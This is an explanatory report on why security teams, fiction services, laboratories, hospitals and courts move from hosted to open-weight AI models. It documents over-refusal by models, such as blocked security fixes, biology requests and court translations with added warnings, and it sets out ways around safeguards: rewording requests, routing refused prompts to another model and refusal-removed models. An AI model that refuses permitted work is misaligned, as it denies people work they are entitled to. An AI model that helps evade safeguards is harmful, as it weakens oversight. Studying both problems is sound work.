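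Ng's team changed models for the security review, but nothing in his letter indicates that it stopped using Claude Code or Codex for other work. He also doesn't say where the open models ran. A hosting company may have run them, in which case the team avoided the refusals without self-hosting.

Ng was already campaigning for open models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an earlier letter about the Hugging Face attack, Ng (2026) accused proprietary model companies of lobbying against their open competitors. He accepted that models should refuse some things, such as detailed directions for harming people, but wanted more emphasis on responsible use. He also had a product to promote, since the tool that rescued the review was the one being reviewed. This doesn't make the refusals less real, but he had reasons to publicise them that a bank's security team wouldn't have.

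He adds that some security officers have told him they are frustrated with refusals by hosted models. He doesn't say how many, or whether any have moved to open-weight models.

The engineer behind ./techtipsy complained about Claude's safeguards but did not move to an open-weight model. In November 2026, after hackers raised the freezer temperatures at an Estonian supermarket, he asked Claude Code whether his own product had any security problems that were easy to fix. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line change, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it.

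Besides the wait, he objected that applying for verification would mean giving up any exemption from data retention, handing over an identity document, and accepting that Anthropic might still turn him down. He had also tried to check whether published exploits would work against his systems, but the older model Claude directed him to resisted too. He points out that criminals can use open models with refusals removed without asking anyone, but doesn't say that he has started using one himself.

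That case shows how a safeguard can stop a deployer halfway through a repair. It also shows why counting complaints would overstate the number of departures, since a developer who is furious about a blocked security fix may still find the hosted model worth keeping for other programming.

### Products that switch models after a refusal

Companies that sell security software have a stronger reason to prepare for refusals, because a block at the model provider can stop their customers' work. Some are designing products that can switch models when one refuses a request. TechTarget describes the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security vendors founded in July 2026. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The alliance has proposed keeping the security data and the rules for handling it separate from the AI model, so that vendors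 can switch models without rebuilding the rest of the product.

These vendors are adding models, and the replacement doesn't need open weights. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that a workflow could move between frontier models, smaller specialist models and ordinary automation when access changes or a safeguard interrupts the work.

Using several models can also catch more vulnerabilities, even when none of them refuses a request. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the major models overlapped surprisingly little in what they found.

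A lab exercise at ExtraHop, which makes threat-detection software, shows that rewording a request can sometimes work as well as changing the model. The team asked AI agents to investigate whether attackers were exploiting a flaw in Windows DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of exploitation. The team then presented the same task as investigating a server that was making connections it had no reason to make, and laid out the work step by step. Most models completed it, though one major model refused every version.

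Rewording the whole request worked here, which is consistent with the student competition results, but it is awkward in an automated product. Customers will name the flaw they are worried about, so someone has to build and maintain software to rephrase their questions.

Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to such refusals a "safety penalty", and advises security teams to measure it by auditing their refusal rates. It sets out four ways to avoid the penalty:

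| Arrangement | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | The team runs its own model on its own or dedicated machines | High upfront cost, months of waiting for hardware, and scarce expertise |
| Model-as-a-service | The team brings a model of its choice to machines that a cloud company manages | Dedicated machines are often scarce, and shared ones may bring filters back |
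| Hybrid fallback | Software detects a hosted model's refusal and sends the request to a smaller model that the team controls | The two models may interpret the same request differently, and the team may have two systems to maintain |
| Collective inference | An industry group pays for and governs a shared model | Members must agree on rules, and may all need the model during the same attack |

The hybrid is closest to what the vendors are building. It also suits cases like Hugging Face's and OpenWorker's, where hosted models failed on a particular kind of work. Its weakness is that the smaller model receives only the requests that the stronger model refused, which may include the hardest ones. In a long investigation, the smaller model also needs enough of the earlier conversation to put the request in context.

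Cisco Talos argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with hosted models that once justified putting up with refusals. It offers no measurements for this, and Cisco sells security products. The claim is easier to test for a particular job than in general. A team could give an open model and a hosted one an old incident whose outcome it already knows.

### Does removing the refusals make a model better at defence?

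Open-weight models can also refuse security work, so some teams may be tempted to download a copy with refusals removed. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. It compared the standard versions of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27 billion), with publicly available refusal-removed versions. All the tasks were defensive and involved finding, explaining and repairing flaws in code.

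On the simpler tasks, the versions differed by only a few percentage points.

| Task | Gemma, standard | Gemma, refusal-removed | Qwen, standard | Qwen, refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether code is vulnerable | 58.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Naming the type of flaw | 19.3% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Naming a vulnerable line on the first guess | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |

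No version was much use for the first task, since random guessing would score 50%. Outright refusal wasn't the main problem. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time on these three kinds of task, and the refusal-removed Qwen gave slightly fewer usable answers than the standard one.

The refusal-removed versions were better at finding vulnerable lines in both model families. The two Gemma versions were closer at finding the underlying cause of a flaw in Java code. The standard version's first guess was right for 29.4% of 180 requests and the refusal-removed version's for 28.3%, a difference of two requests. The refusal-removed version was slightly better at marking the whole faulty region.

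The difference was much larger when the models repaired code. Li and colleagues gave both versions of Gemma 59 real flaws in Java programs and worded each request in three ways. The first was a request for an ordinary code review. The second added that this was an authorised security review, and the third used professional security terms such as "exploitability". The researchers put each proposed repair through a series of checks. The table combines the results for the second and third wordings.

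| Stage reached | Ordinary wording, standard (of 59) | Ordinary wording, refusal-removed (of 59) | Security wording, standard (of 118) | Security wording, refusal-removed (of 118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable repair | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Repair could be applied to the code | 29 | 38 | 15 | 77 |
| Repaired program compiled | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| Repair blocked the known attack | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
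| Program passed all checks | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

With ordinary wording, the standard version was one repair ahead at the final check, a margin too small to mean much. With security wording, it produced no successful repairs. The flaws were the same, so the wording made most of the difference. Adding that the review was authorised backfired, as it had in the student competition, cutting the standard version's usable repairs from 32 to 13. Security terms cut them to 8.

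The refusal-removed version handled security wording far better than the standard version, but it fully completed only 6 of 177 repairs, against the standard version's 2. A team that counted only how often the model answered would greatly overestimate the gain.

The advantage also disappeared in other programming languages with ordinary wording. The standard Gemma fixed 6 of 71 flaws in Python, against 5 for the altered version, and 7 of 65 in C and C++, against 4. Including the Java results for ordinary wording, the standard version fixed 15 of 195 flaws and the altered version fixed 10. These totals are only a rough guide because the final check differed between languages, but they give no reason to expect that removing refusals alone would improve repairs.

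For a team that already runs an open model, these results suggest rewording requests as plain code review before replacing the model. Rewording takes almost no effort and leaves the model's trained refusals in place. But some work can't be disguised this way. Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands, which the model would have seen however the request was worded.

The comparison is a limited guide to that kind of work. Li and colleagues used publicly released copies, so the alterations may have affected more than the refusals. They also tested fairly small models on code, while Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to make sense of an attack that had already happened. Other tests have also given mixed results. In *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), David and Gervais ran security agents through 1,500 complete tasks. According to the paper's summary, versions with refusals removed did much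 better in some model families and worse in others. In some cases there had been no refusals to remove.

In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether Qwen3.6 27B would be enough for a company that couldn't afford powerful hardware. Li and colleagues tested the same model, and even with its refusals removed, its first guess at a vulnerable line was wrong 93% of the time. It may be better at analysing logs, which is a different task, but a small company should test that before an intrusion happens.

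## Why do fiction and role-play services run on open-weight models?

Fiction services turn to open weights partly to escape providers' content rules, but also because of cost, privacy and the fear of losing their only supplier. The security teams mostly moved one task at a time to open weights. A fiction service has more at stake because the model's writing is its product, and a provider's new rule can change that product overnight, as happened to the game AI Dungeon in 2021.

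### AI Dungeon and OpenAI

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Simonite (2021) reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that in the summer of 2020 OpenAI let Latitude try a stronger, commercial version of its technology early, and presented the game as an example of what that version could do. OpenAI was then Latitude's only supplier of language models.

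Many players used the game for sexual stories. A researcher quoted in Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* said almost half of users were involved in adult stories. The model often introduced sexual content without being asked. Utah Business's reporter switched off the game's safe mode, set out as a princess to rescue her kingdom, and soon got something "extremely graphic". In February 2021, Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told the magazine he would rather help players avoid content they disliked than clamp down on it.

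Some of the stories depicted the sexual abuse of children. Accounts differ on who raised this first. Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of the stories and approached OpenAI. According to Simonite's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, a new monitoring system revealed the stories, and OpenAI then asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude agreed with the ban but objected to the options OpenAI gave it. It could build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked consensual sex and fantasy violence. Latitude believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

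Latitude built its own filter and switched it on in late April 2021 without telling players. Some players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." The filter reacted to numbers that looked like ages, so mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. It also scanned private stories, and people at Latitude read some of what it flagged. The software banned some players by mistake.

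Some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that turned out to include unsafe material. It removed that material and trained a new model, then found that the training data for OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe material.

The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Few players defended the banned content. One wrote on Discord, a chat service, that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content but that enforcement would keep expanding. Others objected to strangers reading private stories about adults. Their privacy worries looked justified in May, when about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories appeared on the message board 4chan, though Latitude's moderators weren't to blame. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, the excerpts came from a contractor who was labelling text to help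 OpenAI identify sexual content involving children. The contractor's material included AI Dungeon data that someone had shared without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading players' stories and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes how a request that tripped OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models, so the player could continue. As with the hospital's router, only the refused requests went to a different model, which suggests that Latitude made the change because of the filter.

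Latitude later changed its main provider and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on any single provider. The reasons for this change are harder to separate, because Latitude mentions it alongside stricter privacy terms with its suppliers and the departure of staff whose advice it regretted. Latitude doesn't name the new models or say whether their weights are open.

The false alarms also came from Latitude's filter, not OpenAI's. OpenAI had set the deadline, but a deployer that rushes out a filter for an open-weight model will get the same complaints about harmless mentions of laptops being flagged.

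### The players who left

Some players didn't wait for Latitude to fix the problem. Within days of its announcement, more than 6,000 people had joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a writing service that had not yet opened to testers. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI did not control. It released a test version in June 2021.

Joining a chat server is free, so the 6,000 weren't all paying customers, but Utah Business reported that players were cancelling AI Dungeon subscriptions and looking for an alternative. NovelAI started on open weights, partly to serve people who had fallen out with a company that used a hosted model. A survey of deployers that switched from hosted models would therefore miss NovelAI, along with any other service whose founder read about AI Dungeon and never signed up with OpenAI.

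The open model changed who set the rules for NovelAI's customers, but they still depended on a company, because NovelAI is a paid cloud service with proprietary software. Some people run the model themselves. Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism* describes ChatGPT users who turned to uncensored open-weight models, often free, that could run on their own computers.

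AI Dungeon's current rules show what its maker, Latitude, wanted to change. According to the game's guidebook, Latitude never moderates unpublished single-player stories, and it doesn't flag or ban players for anything they do in them. Filters are still meant to stop the model from writing material that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several responses at each turn, so if the filter rejects one, the player can receive another and may never notice. If the filter wrongly rejected one harmless response in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject three in a row only once in 1,000 turns. In practice this would happen more often, because all three responses continue the same story and the mistakes would cluster.

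Players also choose how explicit the model may be, and a separate setting controls which published stories they see. AI Dungeon's guidebook says that some players like to write adult material but don't want to come across other people's. Latitude kept the ban that OpenAI had demanded but stopped reading private stories and punishing players for what they wrote in them.

### How much role-play runs on open models?

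The largest body of usage data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of open and proprietary models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the marketplace's traffic. Role-play, which included games, stories, conversations with invented characters and adult material, accounted for about 52% of the open-weight tokens. Programming came second, at roughly 15–20%.

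Open models gained ground in role-play quickly during 2025:

| Models | Share of role-play tokens, May 2025 | Share, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | About 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, developed outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, developed in China | 8% | About 15% (the remainder) |

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play because they "are often less constrained by content filters" and because developers can customise them more easily. This is a plausible interpretation, but they had no access to conversation text, didn't ask users why they chose a model, and had no count of refusals.

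The study's own figures give some support to a different explanation, price. Role-play uses an enormous number of tokens at a low cost per token, and the study describes this as a part of the market where open models have an edge. Users paid an average of about $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 for DeepSeek V3, a popular open model. A player who chats with a character for hours every evening will notice a fivefold difference. But price had very little relation to usage across the whole marketplace, so a low price alone doesn't bring a model users.

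Refusals also don't easily explain the timing. Proprietary models lost much of their share of role-play after OpenAI loosened its written rules on erotica in February 2025. The new rules may not have changed what the models would write. But open models were also improving fast that year, and better writing at a lower price could have caused the same shift.

Not all open models attract much role-play, either. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the traffic to DeepSeek's models, while programming made up 40–60% of the traffic to Alibaba's Qwen models, which are also open. Something besides open weights, such as a model's prose style or its reputation among players, must affect which models they choose. Role-play was a tiny share of the traffic to Claude, whose provider bans explicit sex, but programming and technology made up more than 80% of that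 traffic, and Claude's price would have put off many players anyway.

Across open and proprietary models together, about 15% of role-play tokens were labeled adult, a smaller share than role-play's reputation suggests, while nearly 60% were labeled role-playing games. The true adult share is probably higher. The labeling software read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and a romance can take longer than that to become explicit. It also sampled only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and people writing erotica may be less willing to do that. A fantasy game can also conflict with rules on violence even if it isn't labeled adult.

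The marketplace data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and writers who run small models at home, so they don't show what share of all AI role-play uses open weights. The open models in the study ran on hosting companies' servers, so their users had left the proprietary providers but weren't necessarily self-hosting. The category data cover only May to November 2025, before any of the models that now lead the market were released.

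### What hosted providers allow

Anthropic's ban on explicit sex rules Claude out for erotic fiction. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, contain no general ban on sexual or violent fiction for adults. They do ban any sexualisation of people under 18, sexual or violent role-play for minors, and use of the service for "sexual violence". It's unclear whether "sexual violence" covers a crime novel that depicts a rape. A publisher that can't tell might prefer a model whose rules it sets itself.

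OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives more detailed guidance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarises the three tiers of content in the February 2025 version. Sexual content involving minors is always off limits. Restricted content covers hazardous information and sensitive personal data. Erotica and gore are sensitive content, which the model may write in appropriate contexts. It may also transform such material when a user supplies it, for example by translating an explicit chapter.

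OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced this version of the spec and described the relevant part as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". Deployers can therefore test for over-refusal by OpenAI's own standard, which the model fails if it declines a scene when none of the listed reasons applies.

| Request | OpenAI's written rules | Is refusing it over-refusal? |
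|---|---|---|
| A sexual story about a child | A ban in every context | No |
| A gory battle in a fantasy novel | Sensitive content, permissible in an appropriate context | Yes, if the context is appropriate |
| An explicit scene between adults | Sensitive content, permissible in an appropriate context | It depends on the context; for Claude, no |
| An adventure with an eight-year-old laptop | No restriction | Yes |

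Most of the disagreement is about explicit scenes between adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that developers can adjust many of the model's defaults, but only within limits OpenAI sets. Even if a service tells the model that its customers are adult novelists, the model may still treat the context as inappropriate. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No", a user reported that ChatGPT had said explicit content was permanently ruled out. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own rules.

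In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and he defended the decision by saying that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

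The episode showed deployers how fast a provider's plans can change. A company that had designed an adult fiction product around Altman's announcement would have waited five months and then had to find another model. That model wouldn't need open weights, though. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that xAI's hosted model, Grok, has looser guardrails and a "Spicy" mode. A service that chooses an open model over Grok must have another reason, such as price, privacy or not wanting to depend on another company's rules.

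### The case for strict rules

OpenAI had substantial reasons to halt its adult mode, although TechSpot reports that the company cited a need to focus on other products. Its advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the mode, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that error rate held for all of them, about 12 million could have accessed the erotica.

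In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate service for teenagers, ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically enrols users it identifies as under 18 and avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, the children's media group Common Sense Media tested it and found that the guardrails didn't work as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). A provider that can't reliably tell teenagers from adults has to restrict some adults or expose some teenagers, and OpenAI has chosen to restrict adults. A subscription service for novelists has far fewer child users, but it has to work under rules that also protect ChatGPT's teenage users.

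Critics of the adult mode also feared that users would become dependent on it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on concerns that a sexual chatbot "could encourage unhealthy attachments to AI systems". OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research on this risk, which nobody has yet measured well. The worry applies more to a companion app, where someone may talk to the same character every night for a year, than to a novelist who needs one love scene. AI Dungeon falls between the two. Neither dependence nor the difficulty of estimating users' ages gives much reason to refuse to help a novelist write a bloody murder scene.

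The argument about child sexual abuse is the strongest, and AI Dungeon's history supports it. Players used the game to produce stories about such abuse, and the model sometimes wrote unsafe material into the stories of players who hadn't asked for it. A service that switches to an open-weight model can inherit the same problem from the model's training data, with no provider watching for it. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the detection tool and developer guidance that OpenAI released in November 2026.

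AI Dungeon's current system protects privacy in a way that limits enforcement against players who seek abusive scenes. The filter may stop the model from writing such a scene, but no person reviews the attempt, and a player who keeps trying faces no consequences.

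## Do health, laboratory and legal deployers leave over refusals or for other reasons?

Hospitals, laboratories and law firms that run open-weight models mostly give reasons other than refusals, chiefly confidentiality, cost and control. No public account shows a named hospital, laboratory or law firm giving up a hosted model because of refusals. The closest cases are a researcher who compared open models after running into Claude's biology blocks, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which chose to run its own models to protect its data and then found that they also refused requests.

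### Laboratories and Fable 5

Laboratories had the most obvious reason to complain about refusals. Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly protested, angry that users would sometimes not see the switch to a weaker model. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, wrote on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

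Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, and could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic started with a very broad classifier because building a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Precision is hard because medical research can look like weapons research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

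The August update cut biology fallbacks by 85%, which mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A drug company that was unhappy in June had almost the same reason to leave in September, so any slowdown in departures after the update should appear mainly among hospitals.

No named laboratory or drug company has publicly said that it moved to open weights because of these restrictions. The best first-hand account is bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by a researcher who found Claude's safeguards erratic. Claude Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

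In September 2026, the researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models a question from Quick's field about saponin. This compound bursts human cells in a patient's sample so that an enzyme can destroy the human DNA, leaving mostly microbial DNA. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and Quick graded its report at 75%. He gave 85% to DeepSeek V4 Pro and to Kimi K3 at its highest effort setting.

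The test used one question and one judge, so it can't establish which model is best, but it does show that a laboratory could get a good answer elsewhere. The effect of refusals is hard to isolate because DeepSeek's report cost 5 cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15. A laboratory might have preferred DeepSeek even if no Claude model had refused. The two scientists used the open models through OpenRouter rather than running them themselves, and the post doesn't describe them giving up Claude.

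The message that came with the refusal, that Opus 5.5 was more capable than earlier Opus models and had "stronger safeguards as a result", may matter more to laboratories in the long run. Opus 5 had light safeguards and answered what Fable 5 would not. If each new Opus model has stricter safeguards, laboratories that need unrestricted answers will have to stay on an ageing model, get special access or leave.

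Other evidence suggests that open models are good enough to make leaving practical. In July 2026, mattsbiodefense's *Five Things* commented on a test in which the research organisation RAND gave AI agents biology tasks. Anthropic's models had refused most of the tasks. *Five Things* described the open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, as "getting scarily good". But open models aren't a practical alternative for every task, since Kimi K2.6 refused most of the harmless protein-design requests in *RefusalBench*.

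At least one group seems to have looked systematically for a replacement model. *A data brief on frontier LLMs and biosafety* scores models on 15 biology queries that had been refused in actual use and marks which of the models a laboratory could host itself, but it does not document anyone switching. 0dev, a site that summarises technology news, has a headline about a researcher driven to open weights after OpenAI shut down a protein-design project. That summary is second-hand and has too little detail to count as a documented case.

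Laboratories also have hosted alternatives. Anthropic offers looser safeguards to professionals it has verified, and OpenAI launched a model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Some laboratories may still have left unnoticed, because drug companies rarely publicise which software they use.

Anthropic was probably right to restrict scientists in at least one case. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". A scientific job evidently doesn't guarantee a harmless purpose, and a laboratory running an open model has no provider to notice such a user.

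### Hospitals and clinics

Hospitals that run their own models mainly cite privacy and security rules. University Medicine Magdeburg, a German university hospital, launched an AI platform for its staff in March 2025, more than a year before Fable 5 existed. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, 2026) describes how the hospital installed Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model with about 90 billion parameters, on a server with a single high-end graphics processor. The hospital wanted a secure place for staff to try AI on work such as medical reports.

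Two months after the launch, the hospital surveyed the platform's 322 registered users and received 91 complete responses. About 63% of respondents opened it at least once a week, and 44% thought it saved them half an hour or more of work each week. Thirty-four criticised the quality of its answers, often because it invented references. Others complained about uploading data or about performance. Refusals were not among the categories of complaint.

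The survey is weak evidence of how well a hosted model would have served the staff, because most used the platform for routine work such as letters, translations and summaries, which seldom trigger safeguards. But it shows that a hospital can have enough reason to self-host even when refusals aren't a problem, and that users can still have many complaints afterwards.

Radiology provides a similar example. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) built a self-hosted system around isolation and least privilege, meaning each part of the system can reach only what it needs. They cite technical feasibility and regulation as their concerns. A hosted model would have failed their requirements even if it never refused anything, because the data would have left the hospital.

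Self-hosting for privacy can introduce a refusal problem. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland used two small open Llama models to find the main themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They ran the models on university servers to protect the interviews. The models' guardrails caused what the researchers call "substantial narrative erasure", in which the models tended to leave out the violence the men described.

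A less cautious model would not have fixed everything. On average, only about 10% of the themes the models produced matched any that the human analysts identified, although some of the others may have been valid themes the analysts missed. The team chose models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, partly so that organisations with little money could repeat the work.

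In mental health, refusals upset some people without leading them to switch to open-weight models. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had encountered refusals. One felt "infantilized" when he remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor.

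In the survey, both groups rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to neutral. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation in a small sample and could easily be chance. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly share bad experiences.

In the interviews, the professionals generally supported sending people in crisis to human help, though they often disliked how the chatbots did it. One discussed a user who asked where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the chatbot declined, but said a clinician would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug. She gave the example of someone whose landlord would accept methamphetamine instead of rent.

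These views make it less likely that a clinic would leave a provider over refusals to patients, since the people advising the clinic might want some of those refusals. The study is less informative about refusals of the clinicians' own work, such as writing notes. Those refusals were rare in the tests by Flathers and colleagues. One user did switch after ChatGPT refused her, but she went to Gemini, another hosted model.

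### Law firms and courts

Lawyers have a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential, which gives them a reason to self-host whether or not hosted models refuse their requests. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) observes that many firms can't send client material to outside services, which rules out hosted models for much of their work. It describes a workaround in which the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate another system's judgements on American case law. Training took 90 minutes on one workstation. A firm could do the same with published court opinions and then run the model on its own machines, keeping client files in-house.

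A ruling in an American criminal case increased concern about confidentiality in February 2026. Judge Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents that the defendant, Heppner, had used Claude to prepare about his case. According to Best Law Firms' *Court Rejects Attorney-Client Privilege for AI-Generated Documents*, it counted against Heppner that he had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff thought Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. He also pointed out that Claude's terms gave users no expectation of privacy. Running an open model at home would have avoided those terms, but Heppner would still have been acting without his lawyers' direction. The law is unsettled, because another judge protected a woman's conversations with a chatbot in a dispute with her employer.

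Lawyers concerned about confidentiality don't necessarily turn to open weights. The ABA Journal describes a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers that warns against putting case material into the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggests considering enterprise products such as Microsoft Copilot or specialist legal tools such as Harvey.

A defence lawyer who follows that advice may end up using an open-weight model anyway. Harvey used to build its product on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Harvey's new model, Harvey Tenet, was a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Harvey said Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

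Thomson Reuters is the clearest named example of a legal company moving work from a hosted model to open weights. It moved document-review tasks from Claude to its new model, Thomson-1, which is derived from Alibaba's open Qwen. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, gave cost and specialisation as the reasons. He said a company could get useful results by starting from a strong open model and training it deeply for one field. Nolan's account of the two companies doesn't mention refusals.

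Thomson Reuters had little to gain by complaining about Claude's safeguards, so its silence is weak evidence that refusals played no part. Even so, cost and performance are enough to explain what both companies did. Both paid for extensive further training to make the models better at legal work, whereas a company trying to escape refusals could have used an open model as it was.

### The court whose own models refused

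The best-documented refusal problem in law arose on the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's own machines. The court hears between 7,000 and 8,000 appeals a year. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* reports that the court introduced ChatTF in 2025 as an internal alternative to ChatGPT. Clerks and judges use its models to draft translations and summaries in Switzerland's official languages.

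The court kept the work in house for data protection reasons. Brunner (2026), who works at the court, explains in slides that it could not buy computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon to train its earlier anonymisation software, so it bought two specialised processors. ChatTF runs the open models Llama 3.3 and Apertus, to which staff can send unaltered text. It can also send prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini, but it anonymises them first and puts the names back into the answer.

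Anonymising a ruling removes the names but leaves the description of the crime, which is what triggers refusals. The court's criminal cases include detailed accounts of rape and child abuse. Staff found that the in-house models sometimes refused to translate or summarise these accounts, or added warnings that the content was disturbing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happened. The researchers chose 100 of the most severe passages from more than 15,000 documents. Of these passages, 89 were classed as sexual content or content involving minors. The researchers turned the passages into 5,200 requests in four languages and ran each one three times on five open models.

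| Open-weight model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Translations with a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because the passages were so extreme, these percentages would overstate the problem in the court's everyday work. But the warnings matter more here than in most settings. A translation should contain what the original contains, and a clerk may take an added remark about a "horrific act" as an attempt to influence how the court sees the case.

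The results also depended on language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German, so a French-speaking clerk could have far more trouble with it than a German-speaking colleague.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also found evidence that hosted models refuse this sort of material. They needed machine translations of the passages to build their test, and most mainstream models refused to translate some of them. They don't say how many. Like the user who went to Gemini, they first turned to another provider, using Grok 4.3, a hosted model with weaker safeguards.

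Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested smaller open models that a lawyer might run on a desktop computer. They split the facts sections of 200 criminal judgments from the same court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked each model to extract the key information. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the paragraphs in English. The model refused 69.0% when the request began by saying that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court.

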